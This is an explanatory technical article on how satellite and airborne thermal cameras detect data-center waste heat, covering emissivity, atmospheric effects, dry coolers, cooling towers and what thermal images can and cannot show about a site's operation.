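# Thermal infrared remote sensing of data-center waste heat

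## What does a thermal camera measure when it looks at a data center?

Thermal infrared remote sensing uses satellites or aircraft to measure the radiation that surfaces give off because they are warm. Scientists have long used it to track wildfires, volcanoes, droughts and urban heat. More recently, companies and researchers have pointed thermal cameras at data centers, the large buildings full of computers that run AI and other online services, hoping to learn what a site is doing without having to ask its operator.

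A data center that draws 100 megawatts of electricity, roughly the average use of 80,000 American homes, must also shed about 100 megawatts of heat. A thermal camera overhead can detect that heat only in part and indirectly, because it records infrared radiation from the outermost layer of the surfaces facing it. To estimate the total heat from that radiation, an analyst has to know how the heat left the building, how well the surfaces radiate, how the air in between altered the signal, and how the same surfaces would have looked with the computers off.

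### Electricity in, heat out

A computer chip does no lasting work on the world outside it, so the electricity it uses turns into heat through the resistance of its wires and transistors. The light that carries data out through optical fibres removes a negligible amount of energy. Since the building cannot keep getting hotter, heat must leave as fast as electricity arrives. The American Council for an Energy-Efficient Economy (ACEEE) states in a 2026 conference paper that nearly all the electricity computing equipment consumes ends up as heat, and that most data centers discharge much of it to their surroundings.

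The 100 megawatts at the meter power more than the computers. If the computers use 80, cooling uses about 12 to 16 of the remaining 20, based on a rule of thumb of 60 to 80 percent in *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2*, a guide from the industry research firm SemiAnalysis. Pumps, fans and compressors also turn their electricity into heat, so the site still produces about 100 megawatts of heat in total. That total changes if the site burns gas to make its own power, because the generators add heat, or if it sends some of its heat to warm other buildings.

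NLR's *High-Performance Computing Data Center Cooling System Energy Efficiency* describes how heat leaves the computer hall at the National Laboratory of the Rockies, a US government laboratory. The operators require liquid to pick up at least 90 percent of the computers' heat. A cooling distribution unit supplies that liquid at the right temperature and pressure and links it to the building's cooling loop. Equipment without liquid cooling heats the air, which rises into the space above the ceiling and passes through walls of fans that cool it. Both routes end in the same closed loop of warm water, which first heats offices and laboratories. The remaining heat goes to a dry cooler when the weather is cool enough, and the rest goes to cooling towers.

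Other data centers combine a few such machines in different ways. A dry cooler blows outside air over coils of warm liquid, like a car radiator. A fluid cooler also keeps its liquid in a closed coil, but it can wet the outside of the coil in hot weather. A chiller is a refrigerating machine that pumps heat from cool water into something warmer, either the outside air or a second water circuit. A cooling tower sprays warm water over a porous filling and draws air across it, so that some of the water evaporates and carries heat away. Towers are the most common heat-rejection equipment in data centers, according to Berkeley Lab's *Sandia Labs Holistic Data Center Design* (2023). The choice of machine affects how warm a site looks to a thermal camera.

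The chips, the hottest objects on the site, are out of view. The surfaces facing the sky are roofing, fan housings, coils behind grilles, the wet tops of cooling towers, and a good deal of gravel and asphalt.

### How a warm surface radiates

Every surface above absolute zero radiates, and the Stefan–Boltzmann law gives the total power per square metre:

M = εσT⁴

Here T is the temperature in kelvin, σ is the constant 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power, and ε is the emissivity, or how strongly a surface radiates compared with an ideal emitter at the same temperature. An ideal emitter has an emissivity of 1 and radiates about 429 watts per square metre at 295 K (22 °C).

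The slope of that curve, 4σT³, gives the extra power radiated per degree of warming. At 295 K it is 4 × 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ × 295³, or about 5.8 watts per square metre per degree. A roof panel one degree warmer than its neighbour therefore emits about 5.8 watts more per square metre, on top of the 429 that both panels emit. A panel ten degrees warmer emits about 61 watts more. Because the whole landscape emits thermal infrared, a data center's waste heat appears in the image as a slightly brighter patch.

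Much of that glow never reaches space, because water vapour, carbon dioxide and ozone absorb infrared at many wavelengths. Thermal cameras work in atmospheric windows, bands in which clear air is nearly transparent. eoPortal's *Thermal Imaging*, an encyclopedia entry on the technique, lists two windows, long-wave (8 to 14 micrometres) and mid-wave (3 to 5 micrometres). A surface at 295 K emits about 37 percent of its radiation in the long-wave band and only about 1 percent in the mid-wave band. But the mid-wave signal rises nearly 4 percent with each degree, against 1.6 percent for long-wave, and the shorter wavelength lets a telescope of a given size resolve finer detail. By day, however, the mid-wave signal also contains reflected sunlight.

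Even in an atmospheric window, water vapour alone absorbs 10 to 20 percent of the radiation passing through the whole atmosphere, according to Kelsey, Riley and Minschwaner (2022), in *Atmospheric precipitable water vapor and its correlation with clear-sky infrared temperature observations*. Clouds are largely opaque, so a thermal camera above them records the clouds rather than the ground.

Cook and Schott (2014), in *The Atmospheric Compensation Component of a Landsat Land Surface Temperature (LST) Product*, set out the equation that ties these effects together. They wrote it for Landsat, the long-running US series of Earth-observing satellites, but it applies to any thermal camera:

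L = [ε·L(T) + (1 − ε)·L_sky]·τ + L_air

L is the radiation that reaches the sensor. L(T) is the radiation an ideal emitter would give off at the surface's temperature T, and the emissivity ε scales it down. L_sky is the radiation that falls on the surface from the atmosphere. An opaque surface reflects whatever it does not absorb, and by Kirchhoff's law its absorptivity equals its emissivity, so it reflects a fraction 1 − ε of L_sky. The transmission τ is the fraction of radiation that gets through the air to the satellite, and L_air is the radiation the air adds. The sensor measures only L, but the analyst wants T, which enters the equation through L(T).

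### Brightness temperature, surface temperature, air temperature

The simplest way to convert L to a temperature is to ignore the other terms in the equation. The result is called brightness temperature, the temperature at which an ideal emitter would give off the radiation the sensor recorded. Calculating it requires no information about the surface. The US Geological Survey (USGS), which distributes Landsat's images, publishes the formula, T = K₂ / ln(K₁/L + 1), where K₁ and K₂ are constants for the thermal band in use.

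NASA Earth Observatory's *Land Surface Temperature* defines land surface temperature as how hot the surface would feel to the touch, whether that surface is a lawn, the top of a forest or a roof. USGS's *ST algorithm description* explains how a program estimates it for Landsat. The program builds an emissivity map of the scene, uses weather data to model how air absorbs and emits radiation, and calculates the surface temperature from the results.

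The atmospheric correction works well when the sky is clear. Cook and Schott tested it against the measured temperature of water, whose emissivity is well known. Across 259 cloud-free scenes, the mean error was −0.27 K, with a standard deviation of 0.9 K. When they included cloudy scenes, the mean error grew to −8.5 K.

A roof's temperature is harder to measure than a lake's. EUMeTrain's *Physical Concepts*, a European training text on weather satellites, names emissivity as the major source of uncertainty, whereas Cook and Schott expected the air to cause more error. For data centers, EUMeTrain's view seems right, partly because of where the emissivity values come from. Landsat's values start from a database that averages the years 2000 to 2008, according to USGS's *Landsat Collection 2 Surface Temperature*. USGS adjusts them for changes in vegetation, but warns that an anomaly in this adjustment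 produces erroneous temperatures wherever the vegetation has changed significantly since then, as it would have on a maize field replaced by a data center in 2024.

Air temperature is a separate quantity, which weather stations measure with a shaded thermometer 1.2 to 2 metres above the ground. It can differ greatly from the temperature of the ground. NASA Earth Observatory's *What Does It Mean to be Hot?* reports that near Tucson, Arizona, in June 1915, the soil just below the surface was 71.5 °C while the air four feet up was 42.5 °C. The distinction matters for data centers because their coolers heat the air, while a thermal camera working in an atmospheric window mainly measures radiation from the solid surfaces beneath that air.

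### The metal roof that looks cold

Suppose a data center has a galvanized steel roof that is at 20 °C on a dry, clear winter day, while the air is at 10 °C. Galvanized steel has an average emissivity of about 0.83, so the roof reflects about 17 percent of the radiation from the sky. The sky is very cold at these wavelengths. Kelsey and colleagues pointed cheap infrared thermometers straight up in the New Mexico desert for two years and measured clear-sky temperatures of about −40 °C in winter and −10 °C in late summer.

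With those numbers, the equation gives the roof a brightness temperature of about 12 °C in the raw image, if we ignore the air between roof and camera and treat the whole sky as −40 °C. A standard correction that assumed an emissivity of 0.96, as for most ground, would raise the estimate in the surface-temperature product only to about 14 °C. The roof's temperature measured by contact is 20 °C, and the weather station next door reports 10 °C. A concrete yard at 14 °C would also have a brightness temperature of about 12 °C, so the image would not distinguish it from the roof, which is six degrees warmer.

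The effect depends on the metal and the weather. Oxidized aluminium, with an emissivity of about 0.19, would appear to be −25 °C under the same sky. Under a late-summer sky of −10 °C, the steel roof would look four or five degrees too cold instead of eight. Real skies are also warmer toward the horizon than overhead, which reduces the error somewhat.

Satellite images show the pattern. *Refining the Urban Thermal Landscape* (2025) examines cities in semi-arid Africa where most roofs are sheet metal. In a late-afternoon image of Kano, Nigeria, from ECOSTRESS, a thermal instrument on the International Space Station, three industrial estates with large metal roofs averaged 27.5 °C while the rest of the city averaged 32.5 °C. The processing had assigned the estates an emissivity of 0.96. In another ECOSTRESS image, setting the emissivity of metal surfaces to 0.65 raised the city's average from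 39.4 to 49.7 °C.

The direction of that correction is well established, but its size is uncertain. The researchers had no ground measurements of roof temperature or emissivity, and their conversion for the ECOSTRESS image left out the reflected sky, which exaggerates the rise. Some of the five-degree gap at the industrial estates may also be real, since thin metal cools quickly late in the day.

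Even white roofing with a high rated emissivity looks quite reflective when viewed at a shallow angle, according to *Roof Inspections Solar Reflectance versus IR Reflectance*, a guide to thermal roof inspection. The problem is worst on clear, dry nights. A satellite looking steeply down has less of this problem than one looking off to the side.

### Four claims to keep apart

People often make four claims about a data center together: that it is warm, that it is operating, that it draws a certain amount of power, and that it runs a certain kind of computation. Each claim needs its own evidence, but marketing in the field shows how easily people conflate them. SatVu (2025), a British thermal-imaging satellite operator, released an image of a bitcoin-mining data center in Rockdale, Texas, and said it revealed "true operational activity" inside. In *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion*,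 the company goes further and describes thermal changes as "objective, timestamped proof" that a site has passed from construction to operation.

A thermal image can show that a bank of coolers has a hotter surface than the warehouse next door, or a hotter surface than it had a month ago. UP42's *SatVu*, a catalogue page from a marketplace for satellite images, lists what SatVu's customers receive as surface brightness temperature, so comparisons between different materials depend on their emissivity. Comparing the same coolers on two dates avoids most of that problem because the metal stays the same, although the sky conditions may differ.

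A data center can look warm without operating. Sunshine heats an empty building, and load banks, the large electric heaters engineers use to test a new site's power and cooling before the computers arrive, warm the coolers just as computers would. A change confined to the coolers, seen at night and repeated over weeks, is good evidence of operation, so SatVu has a reasonable case there, though "proof" is too strong a word. A cool image is even weaker evidence that the computers are off, because bare metal or evaporating water can mask the heat and make a running site look no warmer than its own car park.

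A thermal camera gives temperatures, which an analyst must convert to watts to find how much heat a data center releases. The conversion figure of 5.8 watts per square metre per degree covers only the heat that leaves as radiation, but coolers are built to send heat away in moving air or water vapour. The analyst has to estimate that share from the design of the equipment, the speed of its fans and the wind.

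Heat provides almost no information about the kind of computation a data center runs. At equal power, chips that mine bitcoin and chips that train an AI model warm the same coolers by the same amount. The evidence that the Rockdale site mines bitcoin comes from sources other than its temperature.

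## How much of the waste heat can be seen from above?

A data center with dry cooling radiates only about 0.2 percent of its waste heat from the tops of its coolers. Nearly all the rest leaves in moving air, which is almost transparent to a thermal camera, so the camera can record only the surfaces that the heat warms on its way out.

Air carries heat away as sensible heat, which makes the air warmer, and as latent heat, which travels in water vapour. A dry cooler adds only sensible heat, while a cooling tower also adds latent heat because some of its water evaporates.

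Sobecki, Garrett and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of Mechanical Draft Cooling Tower Thermal Emissions from Visual Images*, modelled a tower that sheds 400 to 700 megawatts of heat from a gas-fired power plant in the southeastern United States. They set the heat in the exhaust air equal to the heat lost by the water, apart from "small radiative and conductive losses". The radiative loss through the tower's fan openings can be estimated from their size. The twelve openings, each 5 metres in radius, have a combined area of about 940 square metres. If everything visible inside them were 20 °C warmer than the surroundings, they would radiate about 0.12 megawatts extra, at most 0.03 percent of the heat the tower sheds.

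### An example facility

Suppose a data center draws 100 megawatts and sheds all of its heat through dry coolers. Outside air enters the coolers at 22 °C and leaves at 32 °C. The fan deck, the top of the coolers where the fans sit, covers 3,000 square metres.

The airflow follows from the heat that each cubic metre of air can carry:

Q = ρ · c · V · ΔT

The airflow needed to carry away the heat is V = Q / (ρcΔT), where V is the volume of air per second, Q the heat in watts, ρ the density of air (1.2 kilograms per cubic metre), c its specific heat (1,005 joules per kilogram per degree) and ΔT the temperature rise. For 100 megawatts of heat and a rise of 10 degrees, V is 100,000,000 / (1.2 × 1,005 × 10), or about 8,300 cubic metres per second, enough to fill an Olympic swimming pool three times every second.

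Manufacturers' figures support the 10-degree rise. *Dry cooler* (2026), the data sheet for a small two-fan unit, lists air entering at 25 °C and leaving at 34 °C. Kelvion's *Dry Cooler LF-PD203T4H-080Y06D*, for a unit nearly five times as powerful, lists exhaust at 44.8 °C when the outside air is 32 °C, a rise of about 13 degrees.

The deck area depends more on the model. Enex Technologies' *Dry Coolers* (2026), a manufacturer's catalogue, lists a 20-fan cooler that measures 12.2 by 2.5 metres and rejects 2.08 megawatts. About 48 of them would handle 100 megawatts and cover some 1,470 square metres. The catalogue's low-noise models move less air, and the least powerful 20-fan cooler among them would need about 2,650 square metres for the same load. An even quieter range has lower capacities and could need more. Supermicro, which sells coolers for AI data centers, offers modules of almost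 the same size with capacities starting at 1 megawatt. At 1 megawatt each, they would need about 3,000 square metres. A real site also needs spare units and enough capacity for its hottest days, so 3,000 square metres is a fair round estimate, though a compact design could need only half that.

Painted metal with an emissivity of 0.93 radiates about 57 watts more per square metre when it is 10 degrees warmer than its 22 °C surroundings. Over 3,000 square metres, that comes to 170 kilowatts, or 0.17 percent of the facility's heat. About 70 kilowatts of this falls in the long-wave band of 8 to 14 micrometres, where most thermal cameras work.

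Even this little radiation can be easy to detect, because a camera responds to how brightly each patch of ground radiates, not to the total. HotSat-1, the satellite SatVu launched in 2023, can detect temperature differences as small as 2 °C, according to eoPortal. A deck 10 °C warmer than its surroundings easily exceeds that threshold if it fills nearly all of the pixel.

### The same heat spread over the campus

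Dividing a facility's heat by its land area is a common way to judge whether the heat should be visible. If the example facility occupies a 0.5-square-kilometre campus, its 100 megawatts of heat averages 200 watts per square metre.

Midday sunlight is three to four times stronger. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* (2026), a study of air pollution around one such site, reports that sunlight reaching the ground there in the hours around early afternoon averaged 732 watts per square metre from April to July 2026 and 713 in August and September. Sunlight of that strength would deliver about 360 megawatts across the example campus.

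The ratio depends heavily on how densely the operator builds the site. Khazna, a Gulf data-center company, announced a 100-megawatt facility in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with a footprint of 100,000 square metres, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. At full power it would release 1,000 watts of heat per square metre, more than the sunlight falling on it.

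The figure of 200 watts per square metre greatly overstates the waste heat a thermal camera could detect. Sunlight heats roofs and asphalt directly, while the waste heat leaves in the exhaust air. To radiate all 200 watts per square metre, the campus surfaces would have to be about 30 °C hotter than the surrounding land. Averaged over the campus, the extra radiation from the fan deck is about 0.3 watts per square metre, equivalent to warming the campus surface by 0.06 °C.

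### Why a plume of warm air hardly shows

The exhaust air adds almost nothing to the image, even though it is as warm as the fan deck and there is far more of it. A gas emits only at the wavelengths it absorbs (Kirchhoff's law), and clear air absorbs very little in the atmospheric windows.

The main absorber in the long-wave window is water vapour, whose weak absorption there varies smoothly with wavelength and is known as the continuum. Williams (2025), in *Bridging Clarity and Accuracy*, a paper on radiation in climate models, puts its absorption coefficient at 0.004 square metres per kilogram of vapour, for saturated air at 260 K (−13 °C). To move to other conditions, Williams multiplies by two factors:

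κ = 0.004 × (p / p₀) × e^(0.02 × (260 − T))

Here p is the vapour pressure, p₀ is its value at the reference conditions (about 2.2 hectopascals) and T is the temperature in kelvin. On a 22 °C day with a vapour pressure of 12 hectopascals (about 46 percent relative humidity), κ is about 0.011.

A column of that air 50 metres tall and one square metre across holds about 0.44 kilograms of vapour. Multiplying that mass by the vapour's absorption coefficient gives 0.005, so the column absorbs about 0.5 percent of the radiation passing up through it and emits 0.5 percent of what an ideal emitter would. If the whole column is 10 °C warmer than the surrounding air, it raises the brightness temperature by 0.5 percent of 10 °C, or 0.05 °C. A plume 500 metres tall and on average 3 °C warmer than its surroundings would add about 0.15 °C, still far below the 2 °C that HotSat-1 can detect.

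The plume does radiate strongly at other wavelengths. Carbon dioxide absorbs heavily around 15 micrometres, and Williams's formula for carbon dioxide implies that the same 50-metre column would emit roughly 15 percent as much as an ideal emitter at 14 micrometres. But about 170 times as much air lies above the plume as in it, and that air absorbs nearly all the radiation at this wavelength before it reaches a satellite. Observing at a wavelength where air radiates strongly therefore doesn't help from orbit, although it could help a camera on the ground.

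A cooling tower's exhaust, if saturated at 32 °C, contains about four times as much vapour as the example's outside air. Because the coefficient also rises with vapour pressure, a 50-metre column of this exhaust would emit about 6 percent as much as an ideal emitter. With 10 degrees of extra warmth, the plume would add about 0.6 °C to the image, which is faint but no longer negligible.

Once the vapour condenses into droplets, the plume becomes visible both to the eye and to a thermal camera. Liquid water absorbs long-wave infrared far more strongly than vapour does. Lecture notes from Colorado State University (2003) give the emissivity of a cloud in terms of W, the mass of liquid water above each square metre. For a camera looking straight down, the formula reduces to:

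ε = 1 − e^(−kW)

In low clouds, the infrared absorption coefficient k is about 0.08 square metres per gram of liquid water. A plume 50 metres deep with 0.3 grams of liquid water per cubic metre, about as much as a dense natural cloud, would have an emissivity of about 0.7. With 1 gram per cubic metre, which is plausible when warm exhaust meets cold air, the emissivity would be about 0.98 and the plume would be practically opaque.

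When a plume is opaque, a thermal sensor above it measures the temperature of the plume's upper layers, where the exhaust has already mixed with cooler air, not the warmer tower beneath. How often this happens depends on the weather. Sobecki and colleagues describe droplets only 2 to 3 micrometres across, which evaporate almost instantly once mixing brings the relative humidity below 100 percent. The height of the visible plume therefore follows a strong daily cycle. A tower under constant load could have its openings visible on a dry afternoon and hidden by the plume at dawn.

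### The surfaces that carry the signal

The fan deck is the most promising target, but it is not uniformly warm. The 20-fan cooler in Enex Technologies' catalogue has fans 96 centimetres across, and their openings take up just under half of its top. The rest is mostly painted steel, which the exhaust warms from below while outside air cools it from above. Assuming that the whole deck is 10 degrees warmer therefore somewhat overestimates the casing's temperature.

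A sharp enough camera would record the coils through the fan openings, partly hidden by the spinning blades. The coils are warmer than the exhaust air because the water inside must be hotter than the air it heats. In the catalogue's standard conditions, water enters at 40 °C and leaves at 35 °C, while air enters at 25 °C. Coil fins are typically aluminium, which has a low emissivity, but they are only about 2 millimetres apart. Radiation reflects between them several times before escaping, so the gaps behave much more like an ideal emitter than a flat aluminium sheet would.

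A sensor looking down on a cooling tower also sees a mixture of surfaces. *Operational Cooling Tower Model (CTTool v1.0)* (Aleman and Garrett, 2015) describes a program that traces lines of sight from the sensor to the tower and calculates how much of the view is solid deck and how much is throat, the opening where the air comes out. The shroud, the ring around each fan, blocks part of both. The program needs a separate model of the tower to calculate the heat released from the deck and throat temperatures.

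Temperatures measured by looking into a tower's throat also need correcting. In *Radiometric modeling of mechanical draft cooling towers*, Montanaro (2009) identifies the tower's internal geometry and the moist plume above it as the two sources of error that remain after correcting for the atmosphere. A conference paper of the same title by Montanaro, Salvaggio and colleagues (2009) found that the combined correction for both ranges from about 1 to 9 °C. The largest correction is nearly as large as the 10-degree signal in the example facility.

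Transformers are smaller than the coolers but can be much hotter. A large transformer delivers about 99.5 percent of the electricity it receives, so the ones feeding the example facility would release about 0.5 megawatts of heat from a few metal tanks, whose surfaces can be tens of degrees warmer than the air. Part of that heat appears whenever the transformer is connected, and the rest grows with the square of the current. A warm transformer is independent evidence that power is flowing, or at least that the equipment is live. Pipes carrying warm water between the halls and the coolers would also stand out, unless the operator has insulated or buried them.

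Some sites have much hotter equipment, such as gas turbines. *Temporary gas turbines powering a US AI data center* reports an average of up to 54 turbine units on site from April to July 2026, with a combined capacity of about 1.5 gigawatts. Turbine exhaust leaves at several hundred degrees, so the stacks can be the brightest objects in a thermal image. Their heat comes from burning gas, not from the computers.

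The roof of a data hall is the largest surface on the site but among the least informative. The following estimate assumes a well-insulated roof that passes 0.2 watts per square metre for each degree of difference between inside and outside, a figure not based on published measurements of data-center roofs. If the air under the ceiling is at 35 °C and the outside air is at 22 °C, 2.6 watts per square metre gets through. In a light wind, a roof sheds about 15 watts per square metre for each degree of warming, so the computers would make it only about 0.2 °C warmer than the roof of an identical empty building. A roof of 50,000 square metres would pass only about 0.13 percent of the facility's heat.

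At the same air temperatures, a bare sheet-metal roof, as on an old warehouse, would be 4 to 5 °C warmer than if the building were empty, which a good thermal camera could detect. The Federation of American Scientists also notes that data halls often have flat roofs so that cooling equipment can sit on top. On those buildings, a warm patch on the roof is more likely to be a row of coolers than heat coming through from the hall.

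Exhaust can also warm the ground around the coolers. If a wind of 3 metres a second carried all 100 megawatts over the neighbouring land in a layer of air 300 metres wide and 50 metres deep, that air would be about 1.8 °C warmer than the air upwind, and the ground under it might warm by about 1 °C. Most of the heat usually escapes upward, because the air leaves the fans at around 12 metres a second and keeps rising, since it is lighter than the air around it. The surfaces most likely to warm are the gravel between rows of coolers and the roofs just downwind, where eddies behind the buildings pull some of the exhaust back down.

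## How do dry and evaporative cooling change the picture?

The example facility sheds 100 megawatts through dry coolers, whose tops run about 10 °C warmer than the air. If it shed the same heat through cooling towers, the wet surfaces inside them could be about 3 °C cooler than the air on a summer afternoon and 14 °C warmer on a freezing night. An analyst therefore has to identify the type of cooling equipment before interpreting its temperature.

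### Dry coolers and air-cooled chillers

A dry cooler works only when the outside air is colder than the liquid in its coils, so its exhaust is always warmer than the air it drew in. *Estimating data center water use* (Masanet, 2026) gives a rule of thumb that a dry cooler can bring the liquid to within about 5 °C of the outside air temperature. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (Zhang, Masanet and Wang, 2026) treats 30 °C as the common temperature for water entering racks of liquid-cooled servers. By that rule of thumb, dry coolers alone could supply water at 30 °C only while the air stays below about 25 °C.

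On warmer days, a site without evaporative cooling needs a chiller. An air-cooled chiller compresses a refrigerant until it is hotter than the outside air, then passes it through fan-cooled coils. The refrigerant might condense at 45 °C on a 30 °C afternoon, assuming it is a typical 15 degrees hotter than the air. A dry cooler making 30 °C water on a 20 °C evening would have coils at only 30 to 35 °C.

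A chiller's compressor adds heat of its own. ASHRAE's *Cooling Towers*, a handbook chapter from the American society of heating and cooling engineers, gives the traditional allowance for this heat as 25 percent of the heat the chiller removes, and notes that newer compressors add much less. A site that runs chillers releases more heat than one that cools the same computers with dry coolers, and from hotter coils. In cold weather the operator can often turn the compressors off and let outside air cool the water. If separate coolers take over, the idle chillers drop to the temperature of their surroundings.

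According to the Federation of American Scientists, water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors. They pass their heat to cooling towers, so a thermal image of such a site shows the towers and little of the chillers.

### Wet-bulb temperature and cooling towers

If you wrap a thermometer in wet cloth and blow air over it, the reading falls, because evaporating water takes heat from the cloth. The reading settles at the wet-bulb temperature, where the heat flowing in from the air just replaces the heat that evaporation removes. The balance for each kilogram of air is:

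c · (T − T_wb) = L · (w_s − w)

Here T is the air temperature and T_wb the wet-bulb temperature. The specific heat of moist air, c, is about 1.03 kilojoules per kilogram per degree, and L, the heat needed to evaporate water, is about 2.45 kilojoules per gram. The air holds w grams of vapour per kilogram and could hold at most w_s at the wet-bulb temperature. Air at 30 °C and 40 percent humidity holds about 10.5 grams. Cooling a kilogram of it by 10 degrees releases 10.3 kilojoules, enough to evaporate 4.2 grams of water. That brings the vapour to 14.7 grams, the maximum at 20 °C, so the wet-bulb temperature is 20 °C.

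A cooling tower can cool water almost to the wet-bulb temperature. ASHRAE puts the closest practical gap at about 2 to 3 °C, and *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) uses 4 °C as typical of large data centers. On the 30 °C afternoon, the tower could therefore deliver water at 24 °C, which no dry cooler could do because that is colder than the air.

The exhaust is cool for the same reason. Under ASHRAE's standard rating, water cools by 5.6 °C in the tower, so it would enter at 29.6 °C. Air leaves a tower nearly saturated with vapour, and saturated exhaust cannot be warmer than the warmest water it has touched. The exhaust must therefore be below 29.6 °C, even though the outside air is at 30 °C. A common approximation puts it halfway between the temperatures of the entering and leaving water, at about 27 °C.

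Vapour usually carries most of a cooling tower's heat. SIMA Intelligent Buildings' *Chiller Plant Efficiency Series* (2026) puts the share at 85 to 90 percent, with the rest warming the air. ASHRAE's design rule, that 1 percent of the water evaporates for every 6.9 °C of cooling, implies about 84 percent. Akinade, Amanambu and colleagues' *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026) gives a figure of 70 to 90 percent, but this is the share of water withdrawn for evaporative cooling that becomes vapour, not a share of heat.

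On a hot, dry day, evaporation's share of the heat removed from the water can exceed 100 percent. In the afternoon example, each kilogram of air enters with 10.5 grams of vapour and leaves with about 22.7. Evaporating the extra water takes about 31 kilojoules. The water supplies 28 of these, and the air supplies the other 3 by cooling from 30 to 27 °C.

### The same load in two kinds of weather

If the example facility ran at 100 megawatts on that afternoon with dry coolers, water would enter them at 45 °C and leave at 40 °C, and the exhaust would be about 40 °C, based on the water-to-air temperature gaps in the Enex Technologies catalogue. With cooling towers instead, the exhaust and the towers' wet interior would be about 27 °C. A thermal camera sharp enough to resolve both would record a difference of about 13 °C, even though the two sites would release the same amount of heat.

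Sunlight heats a cooling tower's deck whether or not the tower is running, so the deck can be the warmest part of the tower while the openings, which carry the heat away, are the coolest.

On a −5 °C night, the tower can't cool its water to near the wet-bulb temperature, because the water would freeze. EVAPCO, a manufacturer, tells operators to keep the water leaving the tower at 6 °C or above in winter, and a 2010 company bulletin sets the limit at 45 °F (about 7 °C). Water that enters at about 12 °C and leaves at 6 °C would give exhaust near 9 °C, which is 14 degrees warmer than the outside air. Warmer water would increase this contrast.

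On that night, at 80 percent humidity, vapour carries only about 48 percent of the heat, because cold air holds little moisture and the large temperature gap lets the air carry more of the heat as warmth. The tower would evaporate about 2.3 times as much water in the afternoon as at night. That agrees with a calculation in Engineered Systems (2003), in which a tower serving a Washington data center at constant load used two or three times as much water in the peak summer months as in winter.

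Fog, which forms where the exhaust meets the freezing air, would hide some of the night signal. By the cloud formula used above for plumes, a 50-metre column of fog would block roughly 40 percent of the tower's radiation. The fog is warmer than the air, so the tower would still appear about 11 or 12 degrees warmer than its surroundings. Hotter tower water or damper air would thicken the fog.

The dry cooler's contrast that night depends on its fan speed, even though it rejects the same 100 megawatts either way. At full speed, the air would still warm by 10 degrees, from −5 to 5 °C, and the water would be much colder than in the afternoon. If the operator slowed the fans to keep the water at its afternoon temperatures, the air would spend longer against the coils. In the afternoon, the air gained 10 of the 15 degrees that separated it from the incoming water. At night, with a gap of 50 degrees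 and slower air, it would gain at least 33 and leave at 28 °C or more.

Fan speed matters for towers too. Aleman and Garrett note that towers at suspected weapons sites often run for long periods with warm water circulating but the fans off. With little air moving, the exhaust leaves close to the temperature of the incoming water, so the opening can look warmer than that of a neighbouring cell with its fan on, even though the cell sheds less heat. For this reason, their laboratory logged which of a six-cell tower's fans were running while helicopters took thermal images of it for the *2004 Savannah River Cooling Tower Collection (U)*.

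### Coolers that run both wet and dry

A water-assisted dry cooler wets the incoming air before it reaches the coils. Suppose the wetting cools the air 80 percent of the way to its wet-bulb temperature. On the 30 °C afternoon, air would reach the coils at 22 °C and leave at 32 °C, only 2 degrees warmer than the air outside.

According to ASHRAE, such units usually run wet only in summer and fully dry below some threshold between 10 and 21 °C. Switching modes changes the thermal signal even when the load stays the same. At an air temperature of 21 °C and a wet-bulb temperature of 14 °C, the exhaust would be at 31 °C with the unit dry and about 25 °C with the water on. Someone comparing images from before and after the switch might conclude that the site had cut its power by more than half.

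The temperature at which a cooler switches from dry to wet operation varies with the operator's priorities. Zhang and colleagues modelled fluid coolers, also called closed-circuit towers, which can run wet or dry. Median water use across climates was 1.21 litres per kilowatt-hour when the spray came on at 1 °C and 0.03 litres when it came on at 30 °C. The same equipment could therefore run wet for most of the year or dry for nearly all of it.

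Operators often describe their cooling as "closed-loop", but the term may refer only to the liquid that circulates through the servers, while water still evaporates outdoors. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026), a study of data centers' demands on public water systems, describes a 1-gigawatt campus planned for Lebanon, Indiana, that will recirculate its cooling liquid and use no water for most of the year. Its agreement with the city still allows up to 8 million gallons a day, and the study expects the campus to need that much on the hottest days. If between half and three-quarters of that water evaporated, it would carry away roughly 430 to 640 megawatts. On those days, about half of the campus's heat could leave in water vapour and hardly warm any surface visible to a thermal sensor.

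### Rivers, lakes and the sea

Some data centers use once-through cooling, which takes in water from a river, lake or sea and returns it warmer. Masanet lists seawater-cooled, floating and underwater examples, and notes that the method is uncommon. A thermal camera would detect little heat at the buildings and would have to be pointed at the outfall, where the water comes back out.

The site would need about 2.4 cubic metres of water per second to carry away 100 megawatts with a 10 °C rise in water temperature. Warm water tends to float, and its emissivity is well known and close to 1, so a surface outfall is an unusually good thermal target by day or night. SEOS, a teaching site on Earth observation, shows an airborne thermal image of such a plume from a power station. The signal fades as the water mixes. The same heat spread through a river flowing at 100 cubic metres per second would raise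 the water temperature by only 0.24 °C.

### Warmer water for AI servers

Makers of AI chips are now designing servers that accept much warmer coolant. NVIDIA's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub* states that its Rubin-generation servers can take liquid at up to 45 °C and return it at about 55 °C. Zhang and colleagues also cite the cooling company Frore Systems, which advertises a product that cools NVIDIA's previous generation of chips with liquid at 53 °C.

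Under Masanet's rule, dry coolers can work with 45 °C water in air as hot as 40 °C. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, claimed that "no water chillers are necessary", according to Network World's *Raising the temp on liquid cooling* (2026), but the company's own article says chillers are needed for perhaps 1 percent of the year in some climates. Zhang and colleagues calculated that with 45 °C water, dry coolers could manage without chillers for 99.5 percent of the hours in a year on 77 percent of the world's land. Covering every climate zone would take 49 °C water, and Abu Dhabi would need 50 °C.

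Warmer water makes the coils hotter and lets a designer use less air. On the 30 °C afternoon, Rubin's 55 °C return water would be 25 degrees hotter than the air, if we ignore the few degrees lost in the heat exchanger between the servers and the coolers. If the air warmed by two-thirds of that difference, as in the earlier example, it would leave at about 47 °C instead of 40 °C. The coolers would need about 60 percent as much air, and at the same air speed their tops could shrink from 3,000 to about 1,800 square metres.

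A sharp thermal camera would record a hotter target, but a coarse one with a single pixel covering the whole bank of coolers would record about the same extra radiation either way, because the smaller area cancels out the higher temperature. Analysts would benefit more from the consistency of a site that uses dry coolers all year, since it does not switch to chillers or water as the weather changes.

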